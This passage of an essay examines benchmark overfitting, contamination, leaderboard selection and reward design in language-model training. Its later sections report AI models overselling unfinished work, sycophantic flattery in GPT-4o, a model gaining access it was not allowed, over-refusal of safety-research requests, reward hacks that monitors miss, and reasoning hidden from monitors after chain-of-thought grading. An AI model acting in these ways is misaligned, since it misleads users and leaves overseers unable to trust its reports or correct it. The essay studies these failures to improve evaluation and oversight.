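In her example, she weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip to Britain, and all three show a gain of at least four pounds. Three copies of her one-pound book add three pounds on every scale, both before and after the trip. It would be very strange if scales that weighed the books correctly all erred in the same direction when weighing her, so she concludes that she has gained weight. The agreement between the scales persuades her partly because she has tested them on something whose weight she knew.

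Severity explains why some tuned results are fine. Mayo gives the example of a class's average exam score, calculated from the students' own scores. The calculated average was bound to fit the scores, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. Giere had confused fitting whatever the scores were with fitting whether or not the claim was true. In the same way, however much a model was tuned to a benchmark, it is still true that it answered 83 percent of the questions correctly, but it may not be true that it is good at mathematics.

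For a guard against a shortcut, the claim being tested is that the system no longer uses the shortcut. How severely a check tests this claim depends on its false-pass rate, the probability that a system which still uses the shortcut passes. If the rate is 10 percent, a pass is informative, because a system still using the shortcut would very likely have failed. If the rate is near 100 percent, the check has tested almost nothing. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97 percent pass rate means something quite different if the evaluation catches 60 percent of faults than if it catches 99 percent. The false-pass rates in those two cases are 40 percent and 1 percent, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which applies.

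*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* raises the question of how anyone can calculate the probability of a result on the assumption that the claim is false. A claim can be false in many ways. The coding team's detector, for instance, could catch nearly every stored answer but none of the formulas that happen to fit the visible tests. Any single false-pass rate is therefore an average over the kinds of shortcut that systems actually use, and it changes when the mix of shortcuts changes, even if the detector stays the same.

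### A worked example

Suppose that one candidate system in five is free of the shortcut. Clean systems pass the check 95 percent of the time, and systems with the shortcut pass 10 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a system is clean once it has passed:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 0.70

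So passing the check raises the probability from 20 percent to about 70 percent. Now suppose the team has tuned its systems against the check, so that those with the shortcut pass 60 percent of the time. The difference is easier to see if we count a thousand candidates.

| False-pass rate | Clean systems that pass | Shortcut systems that pass | Share of passing systems that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
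| 10% | 190 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 190 of 270, about 70% |
| 60% | 190 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 190 of 670, about 28% |

The team now learns very little from the same pass on the same check, since they could have put the probability at 20 percent without running it. The check became less informative because it stopped separating the clean systems from the others, not because the clean systems changed.

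Mayo would reach a similar conclusion from the false-pass rate alone. She wants to know how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, so she would not use the assumption that one candidate in five is clean.

### Discarding failures and adjusting them

When a system fails a test, the team can discard it and try a new one, or change it until it passes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that these two responses have quite different effects. The post is about tests for misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from what its developers want, but the reasoning also applies to shortcuts.

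The post illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds" into French. The first person who manages it probably does speak French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to the first person who can say the sentence in French, and whoever sees it looks the sentence up. Both winners pass the same test, but Bob's may not speak French.

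With the numbers above, each candidate has a 27 percent chance of passing, so a team that discards failures will need between three and four candidates on average. The chance that the first pass comes on the nth candidate is 0.73ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.27, and the chance that it comes on the nth candidate and that candidate is clean is 0.73ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.19. Dividing the second by the first gives a 0.70 chance that the first candidate to pass is clean, whatever n is. A team that discarded twenty failures has as much reason to trust its first pass as a team that succeeded immediately, because discarding the failures did not change the system that passed.

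This holds only if the candidates are independent and the team knows that one in five is clean. Even if every candidate uses the shortcut, a team that keeps drawing will eventually get a pass, after ten draws on average if the false-pass rate is 10 percent. A commenter on the post raises a related worry, that attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that 40 percent of the team's candidates are clean and that none are. The average is still one in five, and a candidate that passes on the first draw still has a 70 percent chance of being clean. But each failure now makes it more likely that no candidates are clean. If the first three candidates fail and the fourth passes, the chance that it is clean is only 44 percent. If the first nine fail and the tenth passes, the chance is about 5 percent. Training variants of one recipe doesn't produce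 independent candidates.

Adjusting changes the systems themselves. Suppose the team works on the 720 candidates, out of the thousand, that had the shortcut and failed, until 400 of them pass. If it has only disguised the shortcut in all 400, then 480 systems with the shortcut now pass, which is the 60 percent rate in the table, and 190 of the 670 passing systems are clean, or 28 percent. If it has removed the shortcut from all 400, then 590 of the 670 are clean, or 88 percent. To keep the original 70 percent, the team would have to remove the shortcut from about 280 of the 400.

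The post goes further and calls training against a detector "doomed", assuming that a faulty system which fails is always very close to a faulty system which passes. If so, a small change is enough to make a faulty system pass, and adjusting every system until it passes leaves the team with the 20 percent it started from. That is a strong assumption, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are better kept out of it, but agrees that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure.

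In practice, the line between discarding and adjusting is blurred. Developers usually look at why the last candidate failed and choose the next one accordingly, so some information about the check gets into the new system even if they start it from scratch. The post acknowledges this but argues that choosing between finished systems causes much less overfitting than training on the check directly. A team that has discarded thirty systems and studied every failure may honestly describe this as discarding, but its process is somewhat closer to the case of Bob's poster.

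The team can't tell from the results how far it has moved, because the records show 670 passes out of a thousand whether it repaired the 400 systems or disguised them. A team with a single system has even less to go on. It sees some failures followed by a pass, which is also what it would have seen if it had thrown the failures away. The false-pass rate depends on the whole process that led to the pass, so it can't be worked out from the pass alone.

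The team knows that it made adjustments, so it could infer that the rate has probably gone up. To measure the increase, it would need systems that have been through the same tuning and that it knows still use the shortcut. If it can recognise those only by using the check, it will count the disguised ones as clean. The team does have the 10 percent figure, which it may have measured carefully on systems from before the tuning. If it applies Bayes' rule correctly with that figure, it gets 70 percent.

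## How choosing by score fits a system to the test

Discarding failures did no harm in the worked example because a pass meant the same thing however many candidates had failed before it. But a benchmark usually produces a score instead, and a team keeps whichever version scores highest. The more versions the team compares, the more luck is likely to have raised the highest score, so that score tends to overstate how good the version is. This happens even if nobody changes a system after seeing its score and no test question enters the training data.

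### The best of fifty

Suppose a team trains 50 variants of a model, and each would answer 70 percent of all possible questions of a certain kind correctly. The team tests them on the same 500 questions. A variant's score depends partly on which 500 questions it happens to face, and the typical size of this variation, the standard error, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or about 2 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of 50 will on average land 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so it will score about 74.6 percent. On new questions it will go back to 70 percent, like the other 49. The team will probably credit the extra 4.6 points to whatever made that variant different, such as a change in the mix of training text.

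In practice the errors are correlated, because variants tend to get the same questions wrong. If the 500 questions happen to be easy for one variant, they are probably easy for all of them. This raises all the scores together, so picking the highest score doesn't select for it. If the variants' errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how alike 66 real models are at classifying photographs from ImageNet, for years the leading benchmark in image recognition. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6 percent, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between their mistakes, which would cut the excess in the example from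 4.6 points to 2.9. Variants that one team trains from one recipe are probably more alike, and a correlation of 0.9 would cut the excess to about 1.5 points.

| Variants compared | Excess if errors are independent | Excess if the correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 6.6 points | 4.2 points |

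The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, and the size of the test matters more. Four times as many questions would halve every figure in the table. The best of 50 variants with independent errors would gain less than half a point from luck on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, but about 8 points on HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming problems.

Real variants usually differ in ability. When they do, choosing by score is sensible because the winner will tend to be better than average, but the winner's score will still overstate its ability.

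### Letting one score suggest the next experiment

Most teams let each score guide the next version rather than settling on all their variants in advance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this adaptive reuse of the test data. Its everyday examples include tuning settings, choosing which variables a model should use, and deciding when to stop training.

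In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues show how badly choosing by score can mislead, using an experiment on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each made up of 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by a coin flip, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out data, and combined up to 500 of them into a simple model. The model scored over 63 percent on both sets.

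Each check lets in a variable that happens to suit the held-out data slightly, and 500 slight advantages add up. This happens even though the analyst seems careful, testing every variable on data that did not suggest it. Just choosing the best of many candidates does much less damage. The best of 10,000 independent coin-flippers would score only about 52 percent on a test of that size.

The theory shows the same contrast. For k models and n test items, Mania and colleagues put the error on the order of √(log k / n) if developers fixed the models in advance, and up to √(k / n) if they chose them adaptively. Going from 100 to 10,000 models raises the first figure by about 40 percent and the second tenfold.

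In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe how someone who knows nothing about the task could climb a public leaderboard. In a contest with yes-or-no answers, the contestant submits random lists of answers, keeps those that get more than half right, and submits their majority vote. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of the 12,000 answers. The majority vote did well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the rest.

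A contestant who did this would be cheating, but an honest team does something similar when it keeps every change that raised the score and drops every change that lowered it. Because the team's ideas usually have some merit, the procedure is worth following, and the part of the gain that comes from luck is hard to see.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

If developers fit their models to a test by learning from its scores, one remedy is to tell them less. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, does this for leaderboards:

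1. The organiser stores the best score that the team has achieved so far.
2. When the team submits a new model, the organiser computes its score without showing it.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by a set margin, the organiser rounds it, publishes it and stores it as the new best.
4. Otherwise the organiser shows the old best score again.

With a margin of one percentage point, a team can see about a hundred improvements at most, even if it submits thousands of models. What it learns about the test is a short record of when those improvements came and how big they were. The team never sees the small rises and falls that are mostly luck, so it can't build on them. The worst-case error is on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than √(k / n).

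Organisers may not know what margin to set, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it from how much the new model's results differ from the earlier ones, question by question. They ran this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Contestants had overfitted little in that contest, so this mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort a ranking that is already reliable. The evidence that it protects a leaderboard comes from the simulated attack, which it largely withstood.

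The reusable holdout works on a similar principle. Dwork and colleagues' version, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer gets only the training score, which they already had. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the developer gets the held-out score with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout returns no more scores. In the experiment on pure noise, it kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data.

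These guarantees require large test sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder needs about a million test items to guarantee an error of 0.01, and notes that a contestant can defeat it by opening a new account for every submission. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the guarantee with a randomised version. Ignoring constants, the new formula gives about 100,000 items for the same error. These are worst-case figures, and the Ladder may do better in practice.

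A bigger limitation is that both methods protect only against luck. They keep a model's score close to what it would get on unlimited questions from the same source, so they don't prevent a shortcut that works on all those questions. Both methods also need someone to control the developers' access to the test. A team with its own copy of a public benchmark can look at every score, and Google Research warned in 2015 that a company's internal benchmark can gradually become unreliable in the same way.

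### Less harm than researchers feared

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image models on the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) checked whether this had inflated scores on a benchmark of tiny pictures of things such as frogs and trucks. They collected new test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percent for a broad range of models.

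Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, which suggests that overfitting did not cause the drop. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old pictures, the newer ones should have lost more, since their developers had more past results to learn from. Recht's group then rebuilt the ImageNet test as well and reported the results in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy dropped again, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The group concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models handled the difference poorly.

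In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle contests. Somewhat to their surprise, they found little evidence of substantial overfitting, so Park's fall from second place was not typical.

Several things probably helped keep scores accurate. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's test set was large enough for developers to try about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, with a 95 percent chance that every score would be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. That number rises about fourfold because the models are similar. The researchers found that models also stayed similar during large automated searches for better settings and designs. Blum and Hardt also suggest that people who use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the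 previous best are in effect applying the Ladder's rule themselves.

This evidence suggests that luck is a small problem, which fits the small effects that Fregonara and colleagues found. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because Recht's group deliberately copied the original procedure, and any misleading regularity that the procedure put into the old images would probably be in the new ones too. Accuracy was also lower on the new images, so a developer who used the old accuracy as a forecast would have been too optimistic, even though the ranking was right.

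### What language models changed

Researchers who competed on ImageNet shared a set of training images, so a better score generally meant a better method. Language model developers collect their own training text and often don't reveal what is in it. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, the co-author of the Ladder, argues that this threatens the rankings, because a worse model may rank higher if it "crammed better for the test".

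When a team picks the best of several image models trained on the same data, most of the false gain comes from luck and disappears on fresh images. But a team that picks the best of several mixes of training text, as Google and Meta did for Gemma and Llama 3, may be picking the mix with the most practice in the benchmark's kind of question. That gain remains on fresh questions of the same kind, so neither the Ladder nor a rebuilt test would detect the problem, and the team would have good statistical evidence of an improvement.

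A study of training on the test task by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 19 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, until every model got the same extra practice. The researchers chose that date because developers began around then to mention, in their technical reports, steps such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining text or rewriting some of it to look more like questions. Moving the date by a few months made little difference.

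They had 56 models to compare, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, so they needed to separate the effect of date from the effect of size. They fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of a guesser. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. After the extra practice, θ was small enough to be chance.

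The practice material for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K it was about 600,000 worked mathematics problems. Every model trained on this material three times, which took very little computation compared with pretraining. Some older models that had scored about as well as guessing gained ten points or more. The newer ones barely improved, presumably because they had already seen plenty of similar material.

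This alone does not prove that practice caused the original gap, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a similar gap using only older models. They gave copies of these models a single pass through the practice material, and the copies outscored the originals by about as much as newer models had outscored older ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave both groups further practice.

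A second experiment tested whether newer models had memorised test questions. At first, newer models showed no unusual advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored without showing the model a list of lettered options. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models pulled ahead. Memorising the questions should have helped them in the original format too, so they seem to have mainly learned how to take multiple-choice tests.

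Equal preparation also changed which model families looked best, and it made recent progress at a given level of computation look modest. The correction is useful, but an evaluator needs suitable practice material to apply it, and a developer may have private material that nobody else can match. It also shows only which model does best after equal practice, and someone who uses a model as it comes may reasonably care more about what it can do without that practice.

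### Many private entries on a public leaderboard

Companies can choose among model variants by score even on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard launched in 2023 that has no fixed questions. Visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model, and a company can enter many variants.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let a few companies test variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta tested between January and March 2025, all of Meta's shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They noticed that the Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than proprietary models, and learned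 about the private testing when they asked the organisers about this. They say this led them to start the study.

To see what a company could gain from private testing, researchers entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four models from other developers in between. The margins of error were around 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two slightly different versions, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059.

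If those margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high by luck. This rough estimate is more useful than the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Luck is probably not the only reason the chosen variant scores higher, because variants also differ in how well they suit Arena voters, and choosing by votes favors those that suit them best.

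Training can strengthen that effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a model with different shares of data from the Arena. Increasing the share from zero to 70 percent raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the Arena's prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The data helped little on other tasks.

The companies knew how many variants they had entered, and The Decoder's account of Llama 4 suggests that people at Meta knew much more. But a team can easily see choosing the top-scoring variant as ordinary work. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often finish with several candidates of similar overall quality, each better at different things, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard is an obvious way to decide between them. The team would know it had picked the winner, but not how many points the selection had added. Readers of the public leaderboard couldn't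 estimate that either, because they didn't know how many variants had lost.

### Contamination that comes with the model

Many developers download a base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining but little or nothing else, and train it further for their own purpose. Their model can then inherit test questions that somebody else put in the pretraining data.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model will usually go on to produce more questions in the same style. They counted how often it wrote out other questions from the same test that had not appeared in its input, complete with the options and the official answer.

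Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, 85 percent of the science test OpenBookQA and 80 percent of GSM8K in this way. After solving one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in order, including the original misspelling "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74 percent of HumanEval, while the models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced less than 10 percent.

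The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every reproduced question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The corrected scores are not estimates of true ability, because a model could have solved some of the reproduced questions without remembering them. But the method counts only copies that match exactly apart from capital letters and spacing, so it would miss a question that the model had learned in paraphrase, or one that it remembered but did not write out.

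ERNIE copied whole questions in test order, which suggests that its pretraining text contained the test files or something very like them. This doesn't show whether anyone at Baidu knew. A downstream developer would be even less likely to know. They could search every file they had added, find no test questions, and truthfully report that their own data was clean. If they compared two ways of fine-tuning ERNIE, they might prefer the one that was better at bringing out remembered answers, mistaking recall for better reasoning. Even a developer who tries to remove test questions before pretraining can miss some, because the filters for this are unreliable.

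Crude contamination is easier to spot. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained very small models on public test sets. One scored almost 90 percent on MMLU, above the leaderboard's best score of 81 percent, but below 3 percent on each of nine other tests. Anyone who tried that model on something else would have realised at once that it was useless. ERNIE is a capable model, so its ordinary behaviour would not lead a developer to suspect that its scores are contaminated.

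### What a ranking can still show

Hardt co-wrote much of the reassuring evidence about image benchmarks and also the study of training on the test task. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summarised his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

Hardt thinks benchmarks are mainly good for ranking models. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he notes that models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and that models that do better on ImageNet also do better on many other image datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was as different as possible in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, don't carry over even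 between similar datasets.

Hardt expects rankings of language models to be trustworthy only after adjusting for how each model was prepared, for example by fine-tuning them all on the same material. When a ranking averages over many different tasks, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the leading ones. ERNIE's fall from first to last is another reason to be cautious about rankings.

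A leaderboard can rank models correctly without showing developers whether any of them can do the task. If every model exploits the same flaw in the questions, the best one may still come first, but its developers will learn only that it beats its rivals. The team with the coding assistant could find that its assistant ranks above every competitor even if all the assistants, including its own, were fitting their code to the visible tests.

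## The difference between the training developers intend and the training that happens

Picking the highest-scoring variant of a model doesn't change that variant, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores to change the model itself. This happens over a huge number of attempts that nobody reads, so developers rely on their own idea of what they are rewarding. They can be wrong about this for a long time without noticing.

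The intended training pressure is what developers believe their training and selection reward. The actual training pressure is what training and selection do reward, whether or not anyone intended it.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and a grader, which may be a program or another language model, gives each attempt a reward. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely. This calculation doesn't take into account how an attempt earned its reward, so if the coding assistant passes the visible tests with a stored answer, training strengthens that trick as much as it would have strengthened a real solution.

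### How the actual pressure arises

The reward formula is the most obvious source of this difference. Developers usually want several things, such as correct, safe and likeable answers, so they score each quality separately and combine the scores using weights. The model learns whatever trade-offs those weights imply, including ones the developers never thought about.

Training also depends on what information the grader receives. A grader that receives only the model's final report can't check whether the model did the work, so a convincing report is enough. If the grader receives text that the developers meant to leave ungraded, that text can affect the score. Even a grader with the right information makes mistakes, and those that favour the model count as successes.

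The mix of training tasks can push a model towards behaviour that no single task encourages. Anthropic gives an example in its April 2026 risk report on the language model Claude Mythos Preview. The company found that its models were refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced this to an imbalance between sets of training examples about safe behaviour, which had led certain features of a prompt's style to trigger refusals. Correcting the imbalance fixed the problem without any training on safety research requests. An engineer who read the original examples one by one might have found nothing wrong.

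Feedback on one kind of output can also change another kind, because the same network produces both. For instance, rewarding a model's final answers can change the reasoning it writes beforehand.

### A penalty that leaves dishonesty profitable

Suppose that a model has failed at a task. It can admit this, or it can oversell its work by reporting a success. An honest report of failure earns 0. Overselling earns 1 if the grader misses it and costs 1 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share p of the overselling, the average reward for overselling is

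(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

This is above zero whenever the grader catches less than half. At a catch rate of 30 percent, overselling earns 0.4 on average.

Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts in a batch, reports 10 honestly and oversells the other 10, and the grader catches 3 of the oversells. If each missed oversell scores 1, each caught one −1 and each honest report 0, the total reward is 7 − 3 = 4 and the average is 0.2. After the software subtracts that average, each missed oversell counts as +0.8, each caught one as −1.2 and each honest report as −0.2. The oversells then total +2 and the honest reports −2, so training makes honest reports less likely, although no rule penalises them.

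More generally, let G be the reward for overselling that the grader misses, L the penalty if the grader catches it, and H the reward for an honest report of failure. Overselling pays whenever

p < (G − H) / (G + L)

Tripling the penalty in the example lowers the threshold from a half to a quarter. If the grader catches only one case in ten, the penalty has to be more than 9 times the reward. Raising H also helps, but it makes giving up more attractive compared with trying.

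Another option is to remove the gain, so that G equals H and the threshold falls to zero. Anthropic did something like this after early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless steps to finish difficult tasks, such as gaining access they were not supposed to have. It added training tasks that reward the model only for avoiding such behaviour, not for completing the work, because rewarding completion could have encouraged the model to do the same things more covertly.

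Whether honesty earns more reward than overselling in the example depends on the catch rate, which isn't in the rules. A developer who reads the rules will find a penalty for overselling and none for honesty, and will reasonably conclude that honesty earns more. The training records won't expose the mistake either, because they show three penalties, which make the guard appear to work, and seven more successes. To measure the catch rate, someone has to know which reports are false without relying on the grader, for example by checking a random sample by hand or by planting some false reports.

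Anthropic has done some planting by running part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor flagged about 90 percent of them often enough for the company to have treated them as a severe problem. The hacks it failed to flag reliably included stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepts it, and doing only the part of the task that would count towards the grade. Both closely resemble overselling. The 90 percent isn't a value for p, because it counts hacks flagged often enough, not individual attempts, and Anthropic doesn't use this monitor to set rewards. The company also checks its training tasks for flaws beforehand and has fixed many this way. It knows that some got through, but it hasn't measured how many the check misses.

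Models do oversell their work in practice. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes giving large, loosely specified projects to Claude Opus 4.5. The model quite consistently left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the parts that were harder to do and to check automatically. When asked whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted straight away that it hadn't. Redwood Research mainly blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. That would fit the example, but Redwood Research inferred it from one person's unusually demanding use of the models, without access to the training rewards.

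### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, a term *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses for models that seek human approval in unwanted ways. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of ChatGPT's memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Adding the ratings was sensible, since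 a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer to a better one.

A few invented numbers show how an extra signal can reverse the net pressure. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, and user ratings put the flattering one 0.5 points ahead. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank reply leads by

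0.2(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.2 − 0.7w

Once the ratings make up more than about 29 percent of the total, training favours flattery. A developer who inspected the primary signal would find that it was unchanged and still favoured frankness.

OpenAI's tests did not reveal the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in a live comparison with the old one seemed to like it. But that comparison measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had both trained and tested the model partly on approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well.

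OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured it. Experienced employees also talked to each new model before release. Some of them said the updated model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but internal testing didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good numbers. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

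The gap between intended and actual pressure went unnoticed throughout training and review, but by Sunday, April 27, within three days of the release, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first explanation, quoted in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Discovery was quick partly because anyone who used ChatGPT could see the flattery.

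### Graders that saw written reasoning

Users can't easily notice a change in what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Developers and automated monitors read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is cheating or concealing something. If graders read it too, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade, which would make the text less useful as evidence. Several companies therefore try to keep graders from seeing it. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its published description of Claude Opus 4.5 in December, clarifying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

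Four months later, the Mythos Preview risk report disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a training task). The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some of these episodes, the reward code with access to the reasoning included preference models, which score responses by how much people would be expected to like them.

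The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it persisted through the training of three models. It became public about two months after Anthropic described Opus 4.6 in a long safety document in February 2026. Anthropic is unsure how much the error changed the models, but thinks it plausible that Mythos Preview became somewhat better at keeping things out of its reasoning. In one test, Mythos Preview completed a secret side task undetected in 3.8 percent of long reasoning transcripts, up from roughly zero for earlier models, though the error is only one possible cause of the increase.

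This was at least the second such accident at Anthropic, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error had exposed less than 0.01 percent of samples during the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. Redwood Research speculated that many groups had been building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could have made the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks.

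Redwood Research also argued that someone could have found the larger error by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8 percent of examples contain reasoning, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But the reader would have to know that the graders were not supposed to see reasoning. The same audit would have had at most a 1 percent chance of catching the smaller error. A more sensitive check is to change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and see whether the reward changes, which tests how the training actually works rather than how the developers think it works.

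In the same article, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then disclosed a similar accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from May 2026, gives an outside assessment of it. OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects when graders can see written reasoning, and discovered the problem by running it on past training runs. In the case of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the attempts. Nobody had noticed while those runs were under way, and OpenAI had released affected models by the time it published its findings. (Google reported an accident of this kind in October 2026, involving a misapplied penalty.)

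OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards. A score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning also stayed fairly constant over the affected parts of training. OpenAI retrained another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and found no difference in that score.

Redwood Research mostly agreed. It estimated that this evidence removed about 80 percent of its extra concern about the affected models. It was still concerned about weak pressures that act over a very large amount of training. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader marks it down only then. That would be 15 attempts per million overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The average reward and a general score for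 monitoring would hardly change, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. OpenAI's staff considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood Research estimated a chance of around 3 percent that the training had suppressed something of this sort.

### Feedback on answers that changes the reasoning

Training on answers can affect a model's reasoning even if no grader ever sees that reasoning. Redwood Research suspects that this effect has shaped Claude's reasoning more than the accidents did. Claude models don't sharply separate thinking from answering, and they sometimes think in the answer, where graders can see it. If training makes that visible thinking more presentable, the private reasoning may become more presentable too.

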